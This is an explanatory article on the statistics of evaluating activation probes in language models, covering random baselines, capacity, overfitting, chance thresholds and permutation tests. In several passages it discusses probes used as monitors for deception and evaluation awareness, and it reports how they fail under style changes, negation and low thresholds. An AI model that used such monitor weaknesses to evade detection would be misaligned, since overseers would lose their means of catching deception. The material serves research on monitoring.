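# Random-feature baselines and capacity sweeps in the evaluation of probes

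## What a probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained on the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers use it to test whether those activations carry information about a property of the input or of the network's behaviour, such as the truth of a statement or an intention to deceive. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method in its present form by fitting linear classifiers to the layers of several image networks.

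Most probing work now concerns language models, and at least one developer runs probes as monitors in a public product. Probes often score high, but their scores are hard to interpret because a good score can come from structure the network learned in training, from cues directly available in the input text, or from the probe's freedom to fit a small dataset. Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on comparisons. These include random-feature baselines, which apply the same probing procedure to features that training has not shaped, and capacity sweeps, which repeat the procedure with weaker and stronger probes.

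### How a probe is made

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token. To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs each example through the model and stores the vector at that position. Some researchers average the layer's vectors over all the tokens instead. The stored vector is the representation, and it has d coordinates. Each example also needs a label, such as true or false, and N is the number of labelled examples used to train the probe.

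Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes in this way. One of their datasets has 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each statement through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and recorded each layer's 4,096 activations at the final full stop. Each position in such a model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole sentence. They trained a probe at every layer on 1,116 of the statements and kept the other 478 for testing.

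Poulis and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for a representation h is $w^\top h + b$, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. The vector w is also a direction in the space of activations, and an example's score depends only on how far the example lies along it. They found w by logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)})$, and chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable. They first subtracted the training mean from the activations, so they could leave out b. For continuous quantities, such as a city's latitude, researchers usually use ridge regression, which minimises the squared error and penalises large weights.

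The simplest way to build a probe is to subtract the average representation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, which requires no optimisation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this difference in class means to look for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. They computed the direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" in one prompt and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other.

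The penalty in ridge regression is a form of regularisation, and logistic probes usually have one too. The fit then minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i,\;w^\top h_i+b\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example i, ℓ is the logistic loss or the squared error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the probe is free to follow every accident of the training set. A very large λ holds the weights so close to zero that the probe can hardly follow anything. Someone has to choose a value in between, and the choice should not touch the test data. The ridge probes in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), for instance, take whichever of twenty or more penalties best predicts training examples left out of the fit.

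A multilayer probe computes the score from the representation $h$ with a small neural network, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It can draw curved boundaries and use combinations of coordinates. It also has far more capacity, meaning that it can fit many more labellings of the same examples. With 256 hidden units on 4,096 coordinates, it has over a million weights, while the linear probe has 4,096. The extra capacity does not always help. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gained almost nothing from 256 hidden units when they predicted where places lie and when events happened. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the multilayer probe did worse than logistic regression at telling true statements from false ones.

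### How a probe is scored

Training accuracy, the share of training examples that the probe labels correctly, is a poor guide because the fitting procedure picks the weights to make it high. Held-out accuracy is more informative because it is measured on examples that were not used to train the probe or choose its settings, such as the layer it reads from. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes from six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 probes in all, and used scores on a single test set to pick the best layer for each dataset. The six selected probes' scores on that test set were then no longer held out, and the team validated those probes further.

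Accuracy depends on the threshold that separates "true" from "false". The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is the probability that a randomly picked positive example gets a higher score than a randomly picked negative one. If the 478 held-out statements about cities split evenly, they form 239 × 239 = 57,121 pairs of one true and one false statement, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the true statement scores higher in about 51,400 of them. Chance level is 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

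For continuous properties the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

with $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the mean every time gives 0. On held-out data a bad probe can fall below 0.

### Four claims that rest on one score

Suppose a truth probe reaches a held-out AUROC of 0.95. People use scores like this to support at least four claims: that the activations carry the information, that training put it there, that it lies along a particular direction, and that the probe will work as a detector on new data. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and the score is much stronger evidence about some than about others.

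**The activations carry the information.** This claim is the easiest to support, since it needs only a held-out score reliably above chance. Heidari and colleagues make it for evaluation awareness. In each of six open models, their probe at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But a network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot hold more information about the property than the input did, and the claim is close to trivial unless we also know how well the text alone predicts the property. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this for the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, by training a classifier to predict the same labels from counts of short letter and word sequences, without a language model. On two datasets of number comparisons it reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high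 probe score on those datasets is poor evidence about the network. When Garg trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier fell to 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes reached 0.97, so in this case the activations do seem to carry something about truth beyond the wording.

Heidari and colleagues also ran their probe on successive checkpoints of Olmo3, an open model family. The separation between test and ordinary use was already present in the base model. It grew during supervised fine-tuning, when the model trains on example answers, and then levelled off. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning sharpened the signal, but it doesn't establish whether training created it, because the base model had already been pretrained on a vast amount of text and the series has no earlier checkpoint for comparison.

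A probe's accuracy is often taken to show that a property lies along a particular direction in the model's activations. Researchers speak of "the" truth direction or "the" evaluation-awareness direction, compare such directions across models, and add them to activations to change behaviour. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how stable these directions are. For each of ten open models, Noël paired six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, wrapped identical task text in each of the 36 pairs, and computed a direction for each pair as the difference in class means. Directions built with the same wording on different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Poulis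 and colleagues found a similar effect for truth directions. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, turned the direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees.

A probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the direction the probe found, because quite different directions may separate the same examples about equally well. Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. Heidari and colleagues added their direction to the activations while the model was generating text, and had a second language model rate, from 0 to 3, how openly the output referred to being under evaluation. In three of the four models they tried, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points at the most responsive settings. So the direction affects the output in those models, though other directions may too.

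A high score does not show that a probe will work as a detector, which has to run at one threshold and on inputs that its builders did not choose. The threshold alone can make a probe with a good score miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that raised a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms for a monitor to be usable.

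A probe's performance can fall even further on new kinds of input. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues were nearly perfect on held-out statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones only in the middle layers. Deception probes show a similar weakness. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) obtained an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean text, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on varied styles reached about 0.98, even on styles that were not in their training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) doubt that one deception probe can serve every purpose. Their universal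 probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact would have improved it by 0.108.

Probes can still be useful as detectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, so the team changed the probe's architecture and broadened its training data. Google now runs such probes in its Gemini models. For detection, it hardly matters whether training put the information in the network's activations. A monitor that reliably caught attacks from random features would be just as useful, though its accuracy would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

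### Why a score needs a comparison

Alain and Bengio had already encountered this problem in 2016. In one experiment, they trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, and they placed probes before and after each operation in the convolutional part. They measured the probes' error on test images before and after training the network, and used 10,000 validation images to stop training each probe before it overfitted. With the network's initial random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through successive layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

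The network had not yet learned anything when the probe reached 2% error, but to someone who saw only that result, 98% accuracy on held-out images would look like excellent evidence of learned digit features. Random weights followed by a ReLU turn the pixels into many new nonlinear features, and a linear classifier can often find a useful weighted sum of them. Training did add something, since the error had fallen at nearly every layer by the end, but seeing how much it added requires measuring the error both before and after training.

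Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that if a property varies smoothly enough with the input, a linear probe can recover it to any desired precision from enough random features. In their simulation, which had two hidden variables to recover, about 100 random features brought R² close to 1, level with a network trained on the task. Two smooth variables are a much easier target than truth or deception, so the number 100 does not apply to language models, but the general argument does. Each of the four claims needs a comparison suited to it.

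MNIST has tens of thousands of training images, but language-model probes are usually trained on hundreds of labelled examples, sometimes a thousand or two, each with thousands of coordinates. Poulis and colleagues trained on 700 to 1,400 statements per task in four models with d between 2,304 and 4,096, or between 1.6 and 5.9 coordinates per training example. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features would overfit and that its measurements would then be "entirely meaningless". Their warning is relevant at these sizes because a linear probe can generally fit any training labels when N is below d.

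## How few examples and many dimensions distort a probe's accuracy

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe's freedom to fit any training labels when N is below d follows from a counting theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions and a probe that predicts the sign of $w^\top h$, with no constant term. With two labels, the points have $2^N$ possible labellings. Some choice of w reproduces exactly

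$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

of them, provided that the points are in general position, which means that every subset of d or fewer points is linearly independent. In three dimensions, for instance, no two points may lie on one line through the origin and no three on one plane through it. A probe with a constant term b works like a probe with one more coordinate that always equals 1, so d + 1 takes the place of d.

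Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points that the probe can fit produces either one or two labellings that include the new point. It produces two if a hyperplane that fits the old labelling can also pass through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put that point on either side. Otherwise, it produces one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings produce two new ones. Hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1). Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, gives the sum.

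When N is at most d, the sum contains every binomial coefficient of N − 1, so C(N, d) equals $2^N$ and the probe can fit every labelling. When N = 2d, the sum contains half of the coefficients by symmetry, so the probe can fit half of the labellings. For example, a line through the origin in the plane (d = 2) can fit all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. The share of labellings that the probe can fit equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. When d is large, this share falls abruptly as N passes 2d. For d = 4,096, it is about 98% at N = 8,000, 50% at N = 8,192 and 1% at N = 8,400.

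In the technical report *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) proposed that a linear classifier with d weights has a natural capacity of 2d random labels, or two per weight. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues had 4,096 weights and 1,116 training statements, about a seventh of that capacity. If the activations were in general position, these probes could have fitted any assignment of "true" and "false" to the training statements, as long as both labels occurred.

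Real activations may not be in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes this as a rather weak condition, and several common ways of drawing points at random satisfy it with probability 1. If the points lie in a subspace, the theorem still applies, with the subspace's dimension in place of d. However, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the condition usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They prove that in that case a linear classifier can fit at most C(N, r) labellings, where r is the number of dimensions that the points span.

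No probe can fit two examples that have identical activations and different labels. But points that are only close to a subspace can still be in general position, because tiny variations in the remaining directions are enough to make them linearly independent. A probe with no limit on its weights can then fit arbitrary labels by putting very large weights on those variations.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked how often a linear classifier can fit the training set without error when the inputs are language-model activations. They used six datasets of human-written text, covering subjects including sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and factual claims, and activations from each of 28 layers, giving 168 dataset-layer pairs. For each pair they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a separating hyperplane with a wide margin, at three very weak levels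 of regularisation. In 152 pairs, or 90.5%, at least one of the three fits made no error on the training set. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, to all 28 for a set of sarcastic and sincere headlines. A simpler algorithm, the perceptron, reached zero error in 144 pairs.

Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic signal rather than proof, because the optimiser often stopped with a warning that it had not converged. That caveat mostly affects the 16 failures. If a hyperplane makes no training errors, the set is separable whether or not the optimiser converged, so the true number of separable sets is probably 152 or more. Their use of the real labels is a more important limitation. Real labels are easier to separate than random ones when the activations carry any signal, so the test doesn't show that the same probes could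 have fitted an arbitrary labelling.

### Fitting random labels and predicting them

A probe's ability to fit any labels is a reason to distrust its training accuracy, but not its accuracy on held-out examples. Suppose that each label is a fair coin toss, independent of the features and the other labels, and that the probe's builder keeps the test set out of training and tuning. The prediction for a held-out example depends on the training set and that example's features, and the example's label is independent of both. So whatever the probe predicts, it is right with probability 1/2.

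This argument holds for any number of coordinates, any penalty and any shape of probe. On random labels, a multilayer probe with a million weights has the same expected held-out accuracy as a probe with a single weight. Extra capacity raises only the training accuracy, up to 100% when N is at most d. If the labels are related to the features, excess capacity tends to lower held-out accuracy towards chance, because the probe fits accidental patterns in the training set. Over-parameterisation alone therefore cannot explain a held-out AUROC of 0.95.

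An apparent success on held-out data must have some other cause. A small test set can give a score well above 50% by luck, and a researcher who tries many layers and reports only the best will tend to report the luckiest. Information about the test examples may leak into training. Or the input itself may contain enough information about the labels that any rich set of features computed from it will contain that information too, as in the random network of Alain and Bengio.

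Leakage between the training and test sets can lower a probe's measured accuracy as well as raise it. CounterFact contains several statements about the same subject, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Gao and colleagues repeated their evaluation with all statements about a subject on the same side of the split. At the best layer, averaged over six models, the accuracy of their own probe rose from about 84% to 86%, and that of xRFM, a more flexible nonlinear method, rose from about 82% to 86%, which eliminated its deficit of nearly two points. The shared subjects had apparently lowered the accuracy of both methods, and xRFM's more. One possible reason is that a subject may appear in one true statement and one false one, so a probe that has memorised the subject's label gets the other statement wrong.

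Cover also asked how far a training set determines the label of a new point. Suppose a linear classifier has fitted N randomly labelled points. A new point is ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training labels can put it in either class. By the argument in Orhan's proof, the point is ambiguous for a fraction C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d) of the labellings that a linear classifier can fit. In high dimensions, this fraction stays at practically 1 until N reaches 2d and then falls as 1/(N/d − 1). With 4,096 coordinates, half of new points would still be ambiguous at 12,288 training examples.

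Probes trained on a few hundred examples still generalise. Cover mentioned two effects that his calculation left out: real examples cluster by category, and training procedures tend to place the boundary midway between the classes rather than at an arbitrary position that fits the data. A probe's accuracy with few examples depends on how tightly the examples cluster compared with the noise around them. For the simplest probe, this relationship can be derived in a few lines.

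### Two representations with the same signal

Suppose that two equally common classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. An example with label y, which is 1 or −1, then has the representation h = yμ + ε, where ε is noise with covariance Σ. The probe uses the difference in class means. With N/2 training examples in each class, half of that difference is

$$w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ih_i=\mu+e,\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma/N),$$

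which is the true direction plus an estimation error e. The probe predicts the sign of $w^\top h$.

For a new example, $y\,w^\top h$ is normally distributed with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The prediction is right when this quantity is positive, so a probe with weights w has accuracy $\Phi\big(w^\top\mu/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\big)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On average over training sets, $w^\top\mu$ equals $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The average of $w^\top\Sigma w$ is $\mu^\top\Sigma\mu$ plus the average of $e^\top\Sigma e$, which is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/N$. Putting these averages into the expression gives

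$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\mu+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/N}}\right).$$

The term $\mu^\top\Sigma\mu$ measures the noise along the true direction, which more data cannot remove. The term $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/N$ comes from having to estimate that direction. It is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions of the noise, divided by N, so it shrinks as N grows. The number of coordinates affects the formula only through how the variance is spread over them.

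Suppose two representations each have 4,096 coordinates and ‖μ‖ = 1. In the compact representation, the noise has unit variance in 16 dimensions, which contain μ, and almost no variance elsewhere. In the diffuse representation, it has unit variance in all 4,096. Someone who knew μ could project either representation onto it and get two classes centered at 1 and −1 with unit-variance noise, so the best possible accuracy for both is Φ(1), or 84%.

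With 100 training examples, the compact representation gives

$$\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{1+16/100}\big)=\Phi(0.93)\approx 82\%,$$

and the diffuse representation gives

$$\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{1+4096/100}\big)=\Phi(0.154)\approx 56\%.$$

Replacing the random quantities with their averages changes these numbers by well under a percentage point. The difference between the two representations comes from the angle between the estimated direction and μ. This angle is about 22 degrees in the compact representation. In the diffuse one, the estimation error has a length of about 6.4, compared with 1 for the signal, so the angle is about 81 degrees.

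Training accuracy would reverse the ranking of the two representations. Each training example enters w with a weight of 1/N, which adds $\lVert h_i\rVert^2/N$ to its own score in favour of the correct label. In the diffuse representation this added term is about 41, while the scores have a spread of about 6.5, so the probe labels essentially all 100 training examples correctly, and would do so even if the labels were random. In the compact representation the term is only 0.17, and training accuracy is about 86%, close to the held-out value.

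The gap between 82% and 56% shows that the property is easier to learn from the compact representation, so anyone who has 100 labelled examples and needs a detector should prefer it. A cleverer probe would not help with the diffuse one, because when the noise is equal in all directions and nothing is known beforehand about where μ points, symmetry makes the difference in means the best direction available. But the two representations don't differ in how much information they contain about the property. Both allow 84% accuracy, and more examples would bring the diffuse one closer to it. A researcher who found these two scores at two layers of a network would be wrong to conclude that the property is present at one and almost absent at the other. The same mistake is possible when comparing a trained network with a random baseline, if the baseline spreads its variance over more directions.

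Cover's theorem applies equally to both representations. The compact one still has a little variance in the other 4,080 dimensions, so its points can be in general position, and an unrestricted linear probe could fit any labelling of 100 examples in either. The difference-in-means probe doesn't exploit the low-variance directions because it weights each direction in proportion to the data's spread along it. A probe's capacity in practice therefore depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the number of weights, and it can be lower than its capacity in principle.

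Preprocessing can also change the result. Many researchers standardise activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training set. Gao and colleagues do so, sensibly, to keep a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the choice of penalty. But if the 16 noisy dimensions of the compact representation are 16 of the coordinates, standardisation inflates the other 4,080 to unit variance and makes the representation nearly diffuse. The accuracy of the difference in means at N = 100 then falls from 82% to about 56%. If the 16 dimensions are instead spread evenly over all the coordinates, standardisation changes almost nothing. Researchers comparing two representations ought to report whether they standardised the activations and, if they did, ideally repeat the comparison without doing so.

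Real activations are not Gaussian, and their classes rarely share one covariance matrix. Gao and colleagues tested how well theory of this kind applies to real data. They derived the accuracy of ridge-regularised logistic regression for Gaussian features when N and d grow in proportion, then compared predictions based on this theory with the accuracy of probes on subsamples of real data. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86, though this is the best result over a range of penalties. They conclude that the ratio N/d largely governs accuracy, but their test could not separate the effect of N/d from that of N, because d was fixed within each combination. The results do support the general pattern that accuracy at these sample sizes is still rising towards what the representation allows.

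### The error peak near N = d

The difference in means gets steadily better with more data and worse with more noisy dimensions. The error of unregularised regression, by contrast, can be largest when N and d are about equal. The simplest case is a probe for a continuous property, $y=w_*^\top h+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance σ² and the d features are isotropic (independent with unit variance). The exact averages below also require the features to be Gaussian.

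Least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training set. When d exceeds N, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training set perfectly, and standard software typically returns the shortest. The error that matters is the average squared difference between the probe's prediction and $w_*^\top h$ on new examples. Its noise part comes from the inverse of the matrix of feature products, and the known average of that inverse gives

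$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{N-d-1}\quad\text{for } N>d+1,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{N}{d-N-1}\quad\text{for } d>N+1.$$

Both expressions become very large as d approaches N. At N = 800, the factor in front of σ² is about 25 (768/31) for d = 768 and about 0.24 (800/3,295) for d = 4,096. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives the large-sample version of this factor, min(γ, 1)/|γ − 1| with γ = d/N, as part of a theory of linear probes on pretrained representations. In the same theory, the training error falls in proportion to 1 − γ and is exactly zero once d exceeds N, so it does not reveal the sharp rise in held-out error near d = N.

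The wider representation can still predict poorly at d = 4,096, despite the small noise factor. With fewer examples than dimensions, the training set contains no information about most directions, and the shortest solution puts zero weight on them. For isotropic features, this loses a share 1 − N/d of the signal and adds a bias term, $\lVert w_*\rVert^2(1-N/d)$. At N = 800 and d = 4,096, the probe misses about 80% of the signal. When N exceeds d, the bias is zero.

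The peak arises because, when N is close to d, the training examples barely vary along some directions. At N = 800 and d = 768, the average squared feature along the direction where they vary least is only about 0.0004, compared with 1 in the population. Least squares divides by this number to estimate the weight, which multiplies the noise variance by about 2,500 compared with a normal direction. New examples vary normally along that direction, so the large error in the weight ruins the predictions. When d is far above N, the examples are spread over so many dimensions that they vary substantially along every direction they span, and the noise factor falls again.

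Ridge regression removes the peak by limiting those weights. If s is the average squared feature along a principal direction of the training set, a penalty λ multiplies the least-squares weight along that direction by s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.96, a direction with s = 1 keeps about half its weight, while the direction with s = 0.0004 keeps less than a two-thousandth. The penalty therefore removes nearly all the weight along directions where the data provide little information, while losing only a moderate amount of signal along the informative ones.

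If the features are isotropic and the signal has no preferred direction, the best ridge penalty is $\lambda=\sigma^2d/(N\lVert w_*\rVert^2)$. When the signal and the noise both have variance 1, so that $\lVert w_*\rVert^2=\sigma^2=1$, this gives $\lambda=\gamma$, and for large $N$ and $d$ the error of the best ridge probe is $\big(\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2}-1\big)/(2\gamma)$. A probe that always predicts the mean has an error of 1. The following values are for $N=800$.

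| d | Noise term, unregularised | Bias term, unregularised | Total error, unregularised | Total error, best ridge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 768 | 24.8 | 0 | 24.8 | 0.61 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 4,096 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

Without a penalty, a probe on a model of width 768 would score an R² of about −12, and a probe on a model of width 4,096 would score about −0.02, although perfect weights would give 0.5 for both. With the best penalty, the order reverses, and the narrower model scores about 0.20 and the wider one about 0.05, because more weights are harder to learn from the same data. Both feature sets contain the same amount of signal, so neither comparison measures a difference in information. The unregularised comparison also wrongly suggests that the wider model's features are easier to learn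 from.

More data can make an unregularised probe worse for the same reason. At d = 768, the total error is about 1.6 with 400 examples and 24.8 with 800. An unregularised baseline has the same problem. If the real and random features differ in dimension, only one of them may be at the peak, and the comparison then mainly reflects how far each is from N = d.

Logistic regression has a related problem when the training set is separable. Scaling up the weights of a separating hyperplane makes every training prediction more confident and always lowers the loss, so no finite solution exists. Without a penalty, the fitted weights depend on when the software stops. Any positive penalty on the weights restores a finite solution when both classes are present, as Gao and colleagues point out, but its strength still matters a good deal. Across their 36 combinations of model and dataset, tuning the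 penalty on validation data raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points over a fixed penalty of 1/N.

On some datasets the difference was much larger. For hate speech in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tuned probe reached 77.0% at the best layer, the probe with the fixed penalty 69.8%, and the difference-in-means probe 70.7%. The tuned and fixed-penalty probes used the same activations and labels, so the gap of more than seven points came from the penalty setting alone. If a researcher tuned the penalty for the real features but left it at a default for a random baseline, a gap of that size could appear even with no difference between the representations.

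Some researchers reduce the dimension before they fit the probe, keeping only the m principal components with the largest variance. This can work very well when the signal lies in those components. In the model of Njaradi and colleagues, strong compression is best when the data for finding the components are abundant and labelled examples are scarce. Reduction fails when the signal lies in a direction of low variance, because it discards that direction before any labels are used. It also moves the error peak from d = N to m = N, so an unregularised regression fitted to 800 labelled examples is at the peak if it uses 800 of 4,096 components.

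## Setting the chance level and the error bars for a small dataset

### The accuracy that luck can reach

When the labels have nothing to do with the activations, a probe's expected held-out accuracy is 50%, but any single score can fall well above or below that. Suppose that each of n test labels is an independent coin toss and that nobody has used the test items to build the probe. The number of correct predictions then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least k correct is

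$$P(X\ge k)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

The threshold at the one-sided 5% level is the smallest k for which the probability of getting k or more items correct by chance is 0.05 or less. With 100 test items, the threshold is 59, because guessing gets 59 or more correct 4.4% of the time and 58 or more 6.7% of the time. With 20 items, the threshold is 15.

| Test items | Correct needed, 5% level | Correct needed, 1% level |
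|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 16 (80%) |
| 40 | 26 (65%) | 28 (70%) |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 63 (63%) |
| 200 | 113 (56.5%) | 117 (58.5%) |
| 500 | 269 (53.8%) | 277 (55.4%) |

*Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015) has a longer table of this kind for researchers who classify brain recordings. Its entries are one correct item lower than the ones here, so an accuracy has to exceed them, not just match them. For 20 items the table gives 70%, which random guessing would reach 5.8% of the time.

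Combrisson and Jerbi also generated 100 datasets of Gaussian noise, randomly divided each into two classes, and scored several classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation. This method splits the data into ten parts, called folds, and tests the classifier on each fold after training it on the other nine. With fewer than 100 examples, some datasets gave accuracies of 70% or more. The binomial formula predicts roughly this. In their smallest datasets, which had 24 examples, random guessing would give at least 17 correct answers (71%) about 3% of the time. Changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation hardly reduced the spread of accuracies.

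AUROC has a similar threshold. When the labels are uninformative, the standard deviation of AUROC on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative test items is $\sqrt{(n_1+n_0+1)/(12\,n_1n_0)}$. For 50 items of each class this is 0.058, so a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to beat chance at the 5% level.

The binomial threshold assumes that a guess is right half the time, which fails when one class is larger. Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016), in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset with nine positives for every negative, where a classifier that always predicts "positive" is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is only 50%.

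In the formula, n must also be the number of independent items. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Suppose a truth dataset has 100 statements in five paraphrases each. If the probe's successes have a correlation of r between paraphrases of the same statement, the 500 items are worth about 500/(1 + 4r) independent ones, or 167 at r = 0.5.

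### Error bars around a score

A probe's accuracy can pass the chance threshold and still be very uncertain. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured this uncertainty in a simulation with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier that was about 75% accurate. He estimated the accuracy by cross-validation on a small dataset, compared the estimate with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new points, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Combining these results with experiments on brain images, he recommends error bars that contain about 90% of estimates: about ±15 percentage points for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000.

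For 100 examples, the binomial distribution alone would give an error bar of ±7 points. Varoquaux calls this the best case because it assumes independent examples and leaves out the variation from training the classifier on one small sample instead of another.

Many researchers compute error bars from the spread of scores across folds, but these error bars are too narrow. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds, as if each fold were an independent experiment. But the folds share most of their training data, and in repeated random splits they also share test items. Adding more splits therefore shrinks the calculated error bar without adding any labelled examples. With 100 examples and 50 random splits, the formula gave ±2.0 points in Varoquaux's simulation, while the actual errors were ±8.1. With leave-one-out cross-validation,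 where each test fold is a single example, it gave ±7.4 against an actual ±10.3.

### The permutation test

A permutation test finds the chance level by running the evaluation on labels that someone has deliberately scrambled. It has four steps:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels, including preprocessing, the choice of layer and penalty, training and scoring. Record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels within groups of related items.
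3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels and record that score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times, count the b shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, and compute $p=(b+1)/(m+1)$.

If 11 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 12/1,000, or 0.012. The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real labelling is one of the labellings that would be equally likely if labels and activations were unrelated. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave this out. This makes their p-values too small by about 1/m, where m is the number of shuffles, and allows a p-value of zero, which is impossible when the real labelling is counted.

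The shuffle has to preserve whatever structure the labels had. If a dataset has several true and several false statements about each country, shuffling within countries keeps the number of true statements about each country fixed, so recognising countries helps or hurts a probe as much as it did with the real labels. For contrast pairs, such as a prompt with a test cue and the same prompt with a deployment cue, the shuffle swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), which checks statistical simulations with a classifier, proves that shuffling within batches of related examples is valid and shows that shuffling across them is not.

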